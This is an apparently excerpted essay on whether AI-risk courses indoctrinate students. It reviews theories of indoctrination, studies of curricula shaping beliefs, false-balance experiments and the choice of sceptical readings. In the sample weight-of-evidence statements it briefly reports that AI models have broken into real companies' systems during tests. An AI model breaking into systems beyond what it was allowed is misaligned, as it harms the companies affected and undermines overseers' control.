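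On a third group of accounts, only doctrines or ideologies can be indoctrinated. Ranalli objects that ordinary civics lessons promote an ideology when they teach that democracy is just. Supporters can reply that only bad ideologies count, but then they need to know which ideologies are false or unjustified, which is usually what people are arguing about. John White gives the counterexample of a teacher who wants a pupil to believe that Melbourne is the capital of Australia, and so teaches the pupil never to look at an atlas. This looks like indoctrination, though it involves no doctrine.

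Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena define indoctrination by its result, closed-minded belief. *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (Siegel, 2009) quotes their account at length. Closed-minded people cannot or will not give due regard to reasons for a contrary view because of "excessive emotional attachment" to the truth of their belief. The belief has become part of who they are, so evidence against it feels like a threat. Callan and Arena allow that closed-mindedness comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

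Siegel agrees that the result is what matters but describes it as a habit of believing without regard to evidence. The two accounts differ on credulous students. Suppose a class accepts a P(doom) of 30 per cent only because the lecturer is impressive, and would drop it if another impressive lecturer disagreed. Callan and Arena would not call these students indoctrinated, because they are not closed-minded. Siegel would, though he concedes that the case could be judged either way. In a short alignment course, credulity is probably more likely than closed-mindedness, since eight weeks gives students little time to build an identity around a belief.

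Barbara Peterson objects to all accounts of this kind because students may hold beliefs irrationally for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Burtt answers that a teacher's intentions are just as hard to observe, and would ask whether the teaching, over a long period, tends to give students the habit of believing without evidence. This question is sensible for a school but harder to answer for a course that meets eight times.

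### When no single teacher is at fault

In *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), Rebecca Taylor argues that philosophers have focused too much on one teacher and one student. According to Dahlbeck's *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines* (2021), Taylor's account of indoctrination has two necessary conditions. Students must end up closed-minded, and the people who contribute to this must have authority that the students lack. Those people may be spread across a whole system of teaching.

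A field-building course could fit this description without anyone intending it. One charity writes a reading list, a student society copies it, a facilitator follows the discussion guide, and a funder pays the most enthusiastic participants to continue. Each of these acts is easy to defend, but a participant could still encounter the same conclusion at every stage without ever meeting a capable critic of it. Taylor would hold the facilitator and everyone else who had authority partly responsible.

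White replied to Taylor in 2017 that indoctrination still requires someone, usually a policymaker, who intends to prevent reflection, and that teachers can be victims of the system too. This account fits a government ministry better than a loose network of charities and student groups in which nobody is in charge. Christopher Martin's test is easier to apply to a network. On his view, an institution indoctrinates when it uses its authority to support a norm that some belief should be exempt from challenge simply because it is that belief.

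Taylor's definition covers teaching that reinforces closed-mindedness as well as teaching that produces it. This matters for alignment courses because many participants are already worried about AI when they enrol. A course could leave every participant's P(doom) unchanged and still make them less willing to listen to a sceptic. Surveys that only compare average estimates before and after a course would miss this.

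### One class, three versions

Suppose a facilitator teaches 20 students for eight weeks. The facilitator presents the argument that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe, presents it well, assigns its best critics and welcomes objections. Eighteen students leave convinced. A second version of the class omits the critics' readings but is otherwise identical. A third restores the readings, but students who voice doubts stop getting invitations to dinners and introductions to employers. The table shows whether each version counts as indoctrination under each account.

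| Account | Fair class | No critics' readings | Dissent is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (Snook) | No | Only if the aim was to protect the belief from objections | Only if the teacher wants the pressure to protect the belief |
| Method | No | Probably | Yes |
| Doctrine | Only if the argument is an ideology | Only if the argument is an ideology | Only if the argument is an ideology |
| Closed-minded result (Callan and Arena) | Not if students still weigh contrary reasons | Only if their minds have closed, which is now likelier | Only if their minds have closed, which is now likelier |
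| System (Taylor) | Not if students still weigh contrary reasons | Yes, if minds close and people with authority contributed | Yes, if minds close and people with authority impose the cost |

Under every account, agreement among 18 students is not enough to make the fair class indoctrination. The doctrine account classifies all three versions the same way, which is a good reason to reject it, since hiding the critics and punishing doubt are what most people would object to. The catastrophe argument alone is a chain of claims about goals and power, not an ideology, but a course comes closer to teaching an ideology if it adds a theory of history and a way to live.

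Under the method account, the course probably becomes indoctrination once the critics' readings are cut, because students can hardly assess an argument without knowing the best replies. It is only "probably" because a determined student can find the critics online. Under Snook's account, the cut matters only if the facilitator had a particular motive. Cutting the readings to save time is not indoctrination, but cutting them because they unsettled last year's class may be. An outsider could not tell the two cases apart from the reading list.

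To apply Callan and Arena's account, someone could give the students the missing readings a month later. If the students read them with interest and some revise their estimates, the omission was poor teaching but not indoctrination. The charge of indoctrination is much stronger if most students dismiss the readings because they think no decent person would hold such views.

Social costs are more complicated, because they produce silence more easily than belief. A student who nods along while privately doubting the argument has not become closed-minded. Ranalli's own theory, in *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), suggests how social pressure might come to affect belief. It holds that indoctrination works through "epistemically insulating content", which teaches students, among other things, that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously. The argument for catastrophe lends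 itself to such a message, because if everyone's life is at stake, a person who spreads doubt can look dangerous. Sceptics have their own version, which is that only a crank would take the argument seriously.

A teacher's response to dissent can therefore matter as much as the reading list. In slides for teachers, Witmer (2023) contrasts telling students that they should be ashamed of a thought with telling them it seems morally problematic and explaining why. Witmer also recommends praising students who question a claim they might have found difficult to criticise. On Taylor's account, it also matters who puts pressure on dissenters. If only fellow students do, the condition about authority may not be met, but it is met if organisers who hand out fellowships join in. Whether AI safety groups put this kind of pressure on people is a separate, factual question.

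The result accounts explain most convincingly what indoctrination is, because a closed mind is the harm that people fear. But someone planning a course cannot wait to see how the students turn out, so the method account is more useful to them. A facilitator can check in advance whether students will have what they need to assess the argument and whether they can disagree safely.

### Is the word worth keeping?

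Sonia Maria Pavel, a philosopher at Clemson University, thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of indoctrination. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pavel argues that all teaching shapes people in ways they cannot fully examine, so any definition will include a lot of ordinary education. One example is a professor choosing the readings for a political philosophy course. Some students will never take another, and they would practically have to become philosophers to judge whether the selection was good. Pavel also thinks people use the accusation of indoctrination to avoid arguing openly about what schools should teach.

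*If this is indoctrination, we are all indoctrinated* (2022) similarly argues, drawing on psychology and neuroscience, that beliefs rest on emotion more than reason and that nobody can assess their own from an independent standpoint. Michael Hand's *Does Indoctrination Still Matter?* (2025) defends the concept against claims that indoctrination is impossible, unavoidable or desirable.

Pavel is right that no reading list is neutral, and people often do say "indoctrination" when they mean "I dislike this book". But a facilitator who welcomes objections still differs from one whose students suffer for raising them. The difference is one of degree, which Callan and Arena's account already allows for.

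Some philosophers defend closed-mindedness in particular cases. Ranalli mentions students who believe dogmatically that the Earth is round and have never heard the flat-earthers' arguments, which seems harmless. Dahlbeck goes further and uses Spinoza to argue that human reason is too weak to protect a community from passions like hatred, so education needs some indoctrination. Someone who thinks survival depends on public alarm about AI could borrow that argument, but it works only if the teacher already knows what the community needs to believe. The probability of an AI catastrophe is an open question, and students who are dogmatic in either direction won't be able to learn from the evidence of the next few years.

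### China's new textbooks

None of this shows that courses can change what students believe about contested questions. The best evidence that they can is from China, where the government introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010. The Ministry of Education wanted schooling to "form in students a correct worldview". VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* lists some of the aims, including an appreciation of state-owned enterprises.

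Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, were able to study the effects because provinces switched in different years. A student who started high school in the year of the switch used the new books for three years, while one who had started the year before used only the old ones. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces. In its simplest form, their method compares two provinces:

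effect = (new-book students − the previous year group, in a province that switched) − (the same two year groups' difference, in a province that did not switch).

The subtraction removes lasting differences between provinces and any change that affected a whole year group across the country. Another version of the analysis also allows for steady trends within each province. Provinces did not switch at random, because each had to train teachers and prepare materials first. This would distort the result only if something else abruptly changed attitudes in the same provinces and year groups.

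Students who used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They also considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The reform had no statistically significant effect on national identity, and it moved attitudes to protecting the environment in the opposite direction from what the government wanted. The students were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not change significantly.

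The students might have been giving the answers they would give in an exam. Cantoni and colleagues worded the questions to avoid this and found that the pattern of replies did not suggest it. Students at Peking University are also among the best in China at absorbing textbooks, so the effect on other students may be smaller.

These students knew that the Communist Party shaped the curriculum, and they had access to the internet, yet the books still influenced them. Telling participants that a course has a point of view is honest, but it may not protect them much from a one-sided reading list.

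Whether the reform was indoctrination depends on which account of indoctrination we use. The ministry's talk of a correct worldview suggests an intention close to the one Snook describes. We can't tell whether the reform was indoctrination on Callan and Arena's account, because the survey measured what students believed, not how they responded to reasons for believing something else.

### Professors' politics

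American studies have mostly asked whether left-leaning professors move their students to the left. Mack Mariani and Gordon Hewitt wrote in 2008 that the accusation of indoctrination is "fundamentally an argument about change", as Inside Higher Ed reported. Their data covered almost 7,000 students and 3,000 faculty members at 38 institutions, according to Hamilton College's *Associated Press and InsideHigherEd.com Detail Hewitt Research*. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reported that 57 per cent of students kept the same political orientation over four years, while about 27 per cent moved left and 16 per cent moved right. It also reported that the net movement brought students closer to the average for Americans aged 18 to 24 and was unrelated to how liberal an institution's faculty was.

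This design is weak because students choose colleges partly for their politics, and because an average for a whole faculty does not show who taught whom. Woessner and Kelly-Woessner found that students' shift towards the Democrats was unrelated to their own professor's party. Their study avoids the second problem but not the first. The Tech (2008) reported that both pairs of researchers attributed the shift to general trends in the age group. It also reported that Matthew Woessner describes himself as conservative, which makes it harder to dismiss the finding as academics defending their own side.

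Baum, Endara and Paulson deal with students' choices much better in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (2026). They matched university staff to voter records in 33 states and found that, at the average state flagship university, 41 per cent of faculty were Democrats and 12 per cent Republicans. They then studied students' transcripts at one of these universities, where the share of students who called themselves liberal rose from 61 to 69 per cent during college.

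Liberal students there took more courses taught by Democrats, but many had chosen those courses because of interests that went with their politics. Students who moved left during college also took more courses with Democrats afterwards. In a simple comparison, these choices would look like professors converting students, so Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course when different people were teaching it. Few students time a required course to suit the instructor's politics, so which instructor they get is close to random.

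They found no effect. Taking 3.2 more courses with Democrats (one standard deviation) lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a liberalising effect of more than 0.46 points. In the humanities and social sciences, the same exposure appeared to make students about 0.6 points more likely to be Republicans, but this result did not hold up when the researchers changed the sample.

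Part of the explanation seems to be that a professor's party makes little difference to the content of a course. Baum and colleagues searched the descriptions of about 435,000 course sections for phrases associated with liberal causes. Democrats were no more likely to include these topics than others teaching the same course, and the average student took fewer than two courses that mentioned any of them. The researchers could not measure how instructors talked about the topics.

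These findings are compatible with those from China, because the Chinese reform changed what students read for three years, while Baum and colleagues compared different people teaching much the same material. An alignment course on catastrophe is more like the reform, because its subject is the contested claim. The American studies are therefore reassuring about a facilitator's private opinions but provide little evidence about the effect of a one-sided curriculum.

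### University as a whole

A professor's party may have no effect even though university itself changes people. Baum and colleagues' review says that recent studies reach different conclusions when they try to separate the effects of education from differences in who gets it. European research, including a 2024 paper by Apfeld and colleagues, finds that more education makes people more liberal on social issues. In the United States, Firoozi (2025) found that it makes them more likely to vote Democratic, while Kaplan, Spenkuch and Tuttle (2025) found that it makes them more likely to vote but does not polarise them.

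Even if it were well established that going to university changes students' views, that would not show that the teaching caused the change, because students also leave home, make new friends and gain different career prospects. Several studies find that students at more selective universities become more liberal, and that much of this comes from having more liberal classmates. In Baum and colleagues' survey, students were more likely to discuss controversial politics socially than in class. The curriculum may still have some influence. Ainsworth and colleagues (2025) found that the choice between science and the humanities or social sciences in high school affected students' political views.

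If the same is true of alignment courses, the dinners and retreats around a course could influence participants more than the readings do. An organiser who balanced the syllabus but invited only worried people to the retreat would then leave the stronger influence unbalanced.

### How to recognise indoctrination

Mariani and Hewitt were right that anyone who accuses professors of turning students into liberals needs to show that the students' views changed. But a change in views is not enough to prove indoctrination, because good teaching changes beliefs too. For example, students who follow a proof that there are infinitely many primes should all leave believing that there are.

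Near-unanimity on an open question deserves a closer look. In the class where 18 of 20 students ended up convinced, 15 may have been convinced on the first day, so only three changed their minds. Or five sceptics may have dropped out in the second week and never answered the final survey. Either would be a selection effect, and would make the final figure very weak evidence about the teaching.

Better evidence would come from seeing whether a belief changes when the reasons for it go away. A teacher could ask students to write down their P(doom), their main reasons, and what their estimate would be without each reason. Suppose a student writes 30 per cent, and says it would fall to 15 per cent if developers could reliably check a model's goals. If researchers later find a reliable method and the student stays at 30 per cent, the stated reason was probably not what supported the belief. One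 case proves little, because the student may have learned something else worrying in the meantime. A student finding a new reason every time an old one fails would be stronger evidence.

The test should work in both directions. A student who puts the risk near zero because they see AI systems as mere tools should be able to name some behaviour that would raise their estimate, and should raise it if that behaviour appears. Teachers should use real developments or openly hypothetical ones, since faking a retraction would be at odds with teaching respect for evidence.

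Beddor (2023), also in slides for teachers, lists other signs of dogmatic belief, including refusing to reflect on a belief or consider alternatives, and being more confident than the evidence warrants. Overconfidence is hard to judge here because nobody knows what probability the evidence on AI catastrophe warrants. Teachers can more easily observe whether students will consider alternatives, for example by asking them to state a critic's argument in terms the critic would accept. They can also compare students' anonymous answers with what they say aloud. A large gap would suggest that students are afraid to disagree, which is a different problem from being unable to disagree.

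People often keep beliefs after losing the reasons for them, even when nobody has indoctrinated them. So students' stubbornness is evidence against a course only if they are more stubborn than similar people who did not take it. An oversubscribed course could test this by admitting applicants by lottery, giving all applicants the same new evidence some months later, and comparing how far those admitted and those turned away revise their estimates.

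## When does presenting both sides mislead students?

Adding the other side to a one-sided course can also mislead students if it creates false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. False balance misleads because people judge how experts divide by the number of speakers on each side. The psychologist David Rapp, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), gives the example of a broadcaster who pits one climate scientist against one denier. The debate looks even to viewers, although about 97 per cent of publishing climate scientists, or about 32 for every dissenter, agree that people are causing global warming.

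The viewers' inference is understandable. People who lack the time or training to assess the evidence have to rely on experts, and in ordinary life the number of people who say something is a fair guide to how many believe it. But journalists and teachers often choose one speaker from each side for contrast, so the number of speakers doesn't show how many people hold each view.

### Two quotations and a tally

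*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this still happens when people know the true split. Nearly 800 people took part in three versions of an online experiment about ten unnamed films. For each film, a table counted the critics who had given it positive, mixed and negative reviews, and participants estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some saw only the table. Others also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had picked those reviews because they were the two extremes.

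Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided over the other five. In all three versions, people who read the clashing quotations distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effect on scores was small. In the first version, people who read the quotations gave the praised films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the table. The effect on their general impression was much larger. When Koehler asked in the third version how much the critics had agreed, the average rating was 2.5 with the quotations and 3.6 without them.

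A second experiment used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Of the economists, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 per cent disagreed. They were split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38 per cent agreeing and 36 per cent disagreeing. Some participants also read one comment from each side.

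The comments made readers perceive less agreement on the issues where nearly all the economists agreed, but made little difference where the economists were divided. The order in which people saw the percentages and the comments did not matter. On the near-unanimous issues, readers of the comments were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

One of Koehler's questions asked how likely two economists chosen at random would be to share an opinion. For the carbon tax, the answer is about

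0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87,

and for the minimum wage it is about 0.35. The comments blurred this difference. They had no statistically significant effect of this kind when participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, which they could nearly read off the table. Perhaps people remember the numbers well enough but still come away feeling that the experts are quarrelling.

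Koehler suggests several reasons for the effect but does not establish which is right. One is that people are bad at allowing for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment, participants who knew that an interviewed prison guard was unusually cruel still judged other guards by him. Two opposed comments may also make people think of two camps and move towards the midpoint between them, or seeing a conflict may simply make them less sure. If the first reason is right, when a lecturer introduces a guest as "one of the few people who believe this", the class will probably still give the guest's view too much weight.

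### Vaccines and climate change

Two 2013 papers tested false balance on the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that presented both sides, only claims of a link, only claims of no link, or unrelated material. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The perceived division among experts statistically accounted for the lower certainty, which is consistent with readers taking the article's two sides as a report on medical opinion.

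*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes 320 undergraduates in the same four conditions. Those who read both sides were also less inclined to vaccinate their future children. The designs and numbers are so similar that it would be unwise to count the papers as fully separate confirmations.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments with contrarian claims about climate change. Reading these claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view appeared beside them and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. The effect disappeared, and some estimates even rose, when people then read a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence describing how much evidence or expert support each side has. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and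 Rapp think such statements could let journalists report fringe views without making a consensus look like a controversy.

This result is compatible with Koehler's finding that clashing comments mislead people even when they have exact figures. After a statement raises people's estimate, a dissenter can lower it by a smaller amount.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) randomly divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming.

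| What the group read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 68.9% |
| A falsely balanced article | 63.5% |
| An explanation of how false balance misleads, then the article | 70.0% |
| A description of the 97% consensus, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the explanation and the description, then the article | 83.9% |

The article lowered people's estimates of expert agreement by about five points, and the description of the consensus more than reversed that drop. But people who had just read the figure of 97 per cent gave an average estimate 11 points below it. No group read the description without the article, so the article's share of that gap is unclear. The article alone did not significantly change whether people accepted human-caused warming. False balance seems to distort people's estimates of what experts believe more readily than their own beliefs.

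Newer evidence is less direct. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments in which Americans saw a debunked petition claiming that over 31,000 scientists reject human-caused warming. In the larger experiment, people who saw misinformation estimated scientists' agreement at 63 per cent, compared with 72 per cent among those who did not, and were slightly less worried and less supportive of action. This supports the view that perceived agreement matters, but it doesn't replicate the work on two-sided reporting, because a petition with a misleading headcount is a much cruder way to mislead people than adding a second speaker. They also mention German studies in which consensus messages improved people's estimates of agreement but had little effect on their attitudes.

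Rapp adds that people who hear two sides may prefer the more comforting one, and decide not to worry because somebody says they don't need to. A student who hears one speaker predict human extinction and another dismiss the risk has a motive to side with the second.

### American science classes

The best evidence from schools is a survey of 1,500 American science teachers in the 2014–15 school year, reported in *Climate confusion among U.S. teachers* (Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues, *Science*, 2016). Of those who spent at least an hour on the causes of recent warming, 54 per cent emphasised the scientific consensus that people are responsible. Another 31 per cent emphasised the consensus but also taught that many scientists think the causes are natural. Ten per cent emphasised only the second message, and 5 per cent emphasised neither.

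*Mixed Messages* (Plutzer, Hannah and colleagues, 2016), a longer report on the survey, found that more than a quarter of teachers gave "equal time" to perspectives that cast doubt on the consensus. Teachers rarely did this because of outside pressure, and only 4.4 per cent reported pressure not to teach climate change. Many didn't know how far scientists agree. Asked what share of climate scientists attribute climate change to human activity, only 30 per cent of middle-school teachers and 45 per cent of high-school teachers chose the right answer, "81 to 100%". A teacher who believes that a quarter of climate scientists dissent will think it fair to teach both sides. Teachers who thought that governments have no business protecting people from themselves were the most willing to teach both sides, and this political attitude predicted how teachers taught better than their education or knowledge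 did.

A follow-up compared middle-school teachers in 2014 and 2019. The National Center for Science Education, a nonprofit that helped to run the surveys, reports in *Climate change education in U.S. middle schools* that teachers who covered recent warming spent an average of 6.5 hours on it in 2019, up from 4.4 in 2014. More of them emphasised the consensus, but the share who gave time to doubts about human causes also rose, from 35 to 43 per cent. The paper itself, *Climate change education in US middle schools* (2024), concludes that mixed messages remained common. Teaching more about a consensus evidently does not displace false balance.

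These surveys record what teachers say they do, and the effect on students may be smaller than the surveys suggest. Stevenson, Peterson and Bradshaw (2016), in *How Climate Change Beliefs among U.S. Teachers Do and Do Not Translate*, surveyed 24 North Carolina teachers and 369 of their students. Whether teachers thought that people cause global warming did not predict whether their students thought so, while students who knew more climate science were more likely to accept human causes. This is mildly reassuring, but the study could hardly have detected the influence of teachers' beliefs, because 88 per cent of the students had teachers who gave the same answer, that the causes are both human and natural. Stevenson and colleagues also did not observe any lessons.

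### One side and a false consensus

A course makes the opposite error when it shows one side of an unresolved dispute and students conclude that experts agree. That conclusion could be called "false consensus", though psychologists use the term more narrowly, for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their beliefs. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), a paper on Twitter arguments about COVID-19 science, distinguishes that tendency from "illusory consensus", in which people rely on secondary sources and lose sight of the primary ones. For example, in one study, most of the blogs denying climate change relied on a single scientist with inadequate credentials.

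Both can happen in an alignment course. A facilitator whose friends and colleagues nearly all worry about extinction may overestimate how many AI researchers do, much as the science teachers misjudged the views of climate scientists. Reading lists can also make one source look like several. For example, two of the five core readings on catastrophe at MIT's student group come from the same nonprofit. In an afternoon, an organiser could trace each reading's main argument back to where it first appeared and see how many independent sources the list has.

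No experiment seems to have tested how a one-sided course affects students' beliefs about what experts think. Koehler's third film experiment comes closest. A further group saw the tally along with two similar quotations from typical, middling reviews. They rated the critics' agreement at 4.5, compared with 3.6 for people who saw only the tally. Two similar quotations can therefore make experts seem more united than the tally alone suggests, at least for films.

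Koehler also cites earlier work in which people who heard only one side of a legal case were more confident in their predictions but less accurate than people who heard both. This is the more worrying finding for teachers, because confident students make a course look successful. A lecturer can't tell from an end-of-course survey of students' confidence whether they heard enough.

### What counts as balance on AI?

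Courses clearly shouldn't stage a debate about whether AI models have broken into real companies' systems. Presenting both sides is safe when experts are evenly divided, because in Koehler's study, comments from both sides did little harm when economists were split over the minimum wage.

Opinion on AI catastrophe is distributed differently, with most people between the extremes. A debate between Roman Yampolskiy, who is nearly certain of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who all but rules it out, would show students only the extremes, much like Koehler's pairing of the warmest and harshest reviews.

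Even a teacher acting in good faith can mislead students by staging a debate with equal numbers on each side. Which side's support gets exaggerated depends on the question. Most researchers think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, so a two-against-two debate on whether it is likely to would exaggerate support for the worried side. If the question were whether the risk is large enough to deserve serious effort, the same split would probably exaggerate support for the dismissive side, because many people who think extinction is unlikely still want someone to work on the danger.

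People disagree even about how much weight each side should get. Cook and colleagues could check people's estimates against a figure of 97 per cent, which comes from several studies of climate scientists and their papers. No such figure exists for AI. The groups that have given estimates differ widely, and each has some claim to be the relevant experts, so the choice of group largely determines the answer.

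The weight of opinion is also different from the weight of evidence. Sharon Dunwoody, whom Koehler quotes, advised journalists to find out where "the bulk of evidence and expert thought" lies. On climate change the two agree, because scientists formed their opinions by studying the evidence. But many of the AI researchers surveyed had thought little about extinction, so a teacher should not present their answers as conclusions they reached by studying the question.

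Teachers still need to tell students how much expert support each view has. If two groups of experts disagree, saying how each group leans is more accurate than letting students infer it from the choice of guest speakers.

### Which critics should a course assign?

In 2023, a philosophy lecturer at Queens College in New York posted a syllabus for a course on AI risk online and asked for suggestions. The fifteen-week course included readings by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord on the dangers of AI. Students would also read a standard AI textbook, a survey of the harms of language models, and Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility, but the syllabus devoted no week to people who reject the argument for catastrophe.

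One commenter, who expected to side with the lecturer at least four times out of five, asked whether students would learn that some people disagree vigorously. The commenter wanted students to be able to distinguish uncontroversial facts, claims that the lecturer firmly believed but colleagues might find crazy, and best guesses. This is an excellent request, because labeling each claim would take almost no class time and would help even if the reading list stayed the same.

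People then argued about which critics to add. One suggested scattering LeCun's articles and tweets through the course. Another objected that a syllabus should have the best considerations on every side, regardless of how famous their authors are, and that weak arguments by influential people mainly teach students about the social side of the dispute. A defender of including LeCun conceded that his arguments were poor but thought they were representative of the debate. LeCun is an influential AI expert, so nobody could accuse the lecturer of picking an easy target.

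Each rule has merit. Students who never read the prominent critics will be unprepared when they meet those arguments at work or in the news, and may wrongly assume that no serious scientist holds them. But influential people are not always typical. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a probability at least 500 times as high as LeCun's, so a class that took his view as typical would badly misjudge mainstream opinion.

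Choosing critics by quality is better for finding the truth, but it leaves the choice to the person whose views they are attacking. One participant quoted a reviewer who had looked for sceptical work as deep as the best work on the worried side and found only three short pieces worth recommending. The participant noticed that two of the three were by people in AI safety playing devil's advocate, including Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. Her list of counterarguments may well be the best of the three, but worried readers will tend to rate highly the critics who already accept most of their premises. Critics who reject the whole framing of the problem will seem to them to have missed the point.

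Another commenter did not know how to teach opinions that seemed plainly bad, and feared that having students criticise them would feel like gloating. That fear is justified. If the only sceptical reading is one the lecturer expects the class to easily refute, students learn that scepticism is silly, even though the syllabus looks balanced to an outsider.

A teacher can avoid most of these problems by asking an informed sceptic to choose the sceptical readings. If that isn't possible, the teacher can check whether people who hold the view would accept the reading as a good statement of it. Students can learn from surveys how many experts take each position, so the readings don't have to show that too. Good material is also easier to find now. A commenter recommended David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and since then Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have set out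 their case that AI is a normal technology.

### Two weight-of-evidence statements

A lecturer who wants to give students the figures might write:

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent.

This statement names its source, so students can check it. But it wrongly suggests that all 2,778 researchers answered that question. It also leaves out the higher median that another wording of the question produced, the wide spread of answers, and the views of superforecasters and people who study the risk for a living. Worst of all, "5 per cent" sounds like a measurement, so the statement could correct a false balance but leave students believing that experts have agreed on the number.

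A second lecturer might prefer words:

Nobody seriously disputes that AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests, but experts disagree about whether far more capable systems could permanently take control from people. Most AI researchers think this is unlikely, though many of them think it likely enough to guard against. Skilled forecasters tend to be less worried than AI researchers, and people who work on existential risk tend to be more worried.

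This wording is better because it separates the settled claim from the open one, says who believes what, and leaves room for people in the middle. But "unlikely" is vague. It covers both 1 per cent and 40 per cent, and students will assume whatever figure they already had in mind. Koehler cites research in which describing a dissenter in words as one of the few who disagree did not entirely undo the effect of false balance.

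A sceptic would also object that the statement opens with the break-ins, so students read about the disagreement just after an alarming fact. This order might matter. In Koehler's economics experiment, people were more willing to base policy on the experts' views when the first comment they read came from an economist who agreed with the statement under discussion. The lecturer could add that none of the models in the break-ins tried to keep power, which is equally well established and supports the other side.

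The last sentence has a different problem. It doesn't explain why the people closest to the subject worry most. They may know more, or people who were already worried may have chosen to work on it. The lecturer should mention both possibilities, or students will pick whichever they prefer.

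## What kinds of teaching change students' views?

Students can learn how experts divide on a question without changing their own opinion. Research on what changes opinions often mixes four outcomes, even though teaching can change one without changing the others. Belief is what a student thinks is true, such as their P(doom). Confidence is how firmly they hold that belief. Two students may both put the risk at 10 per cent, but one would rule out anything above 15 per cent while the other would find 50 per cent reasonable. Understanding of the other side is the ability to state an opponent's reasons accurately. Behaviour is what students do after the class.

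### One class on eating meat

The closest experiment to a class on AI catastrophe is about the ethics of eating meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other read an article by Peter Singer, which argues that people should give to effective charities instead of buying luxuries. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and students could watch a related video at home. Neither group had an opposing article to read, though the assistants raised arguments on both sides.

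About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had discussed charity. The two groups' averages were only about 0.6 points apart on a scale from −3 to +3. The percentages make the effect of one class look larger because many students were near the middle of the scale, where a small movement can turn a "no" into a "yes".

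The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said about their diets. They looked especially at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Many students seem to have bought slightly less meat, but only one student's receipts clearly suggest that they became vegetarian.

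Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would have no detectable effect on purchases, while Cokelet and Singer had predicted an effect. The result is somewhat easier to trust because it went against one of the researchers' own predictions. But the groups were not fully random. Students chose their discussion sections without knowing the topics, and the assistants chose which topic to teach. A second test found no effect. The researchers sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with a good vegan menu, and 10 per cent of those who used them in each group chose something without meat. Only a third of the vouchers were redeemed, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. Nina Strohminger, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

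The charity class shows that the result depends on the topic. Singer is a famous advocate, and his article was as one-sided as Rachels's. Yet the students who read it were slightly less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge, and they may also have learned from the article to count their restaurant meals as luxuries.

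### Film, friends or argument?

The first experiment could not show what had changed students' minds. Every assistant who taught the meat class was a vegetarian, and over half of the students had watched at least part of a video of factory farms. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most, then the video, and rational argument least. His co-authors thought argument had played a larger role.

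Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested these explanations on 730 students. All the students read Rachels, but only half saw the film, and most of the assistants ate meat. Among students who answered questionnaires before and after the class, the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. This part of the study had no control group, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same questions twice. However, the first experiment had a control group and found a similar difference.

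The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Afterwards, 51 per cent of those who had seen it agreed with Rachels's conclusion, compared with 56 per cent of those who hadn't. The film may have had more effect on what people bought.

| Students | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 study: charity class | 52% | 52% |
| 2020 study: meat class | 52% | 45% |
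| 2023 study: neither class nor film | 52% | 53% |
| 2023 study: meat class, no film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023 study: meat class and film | 51% | 37% |

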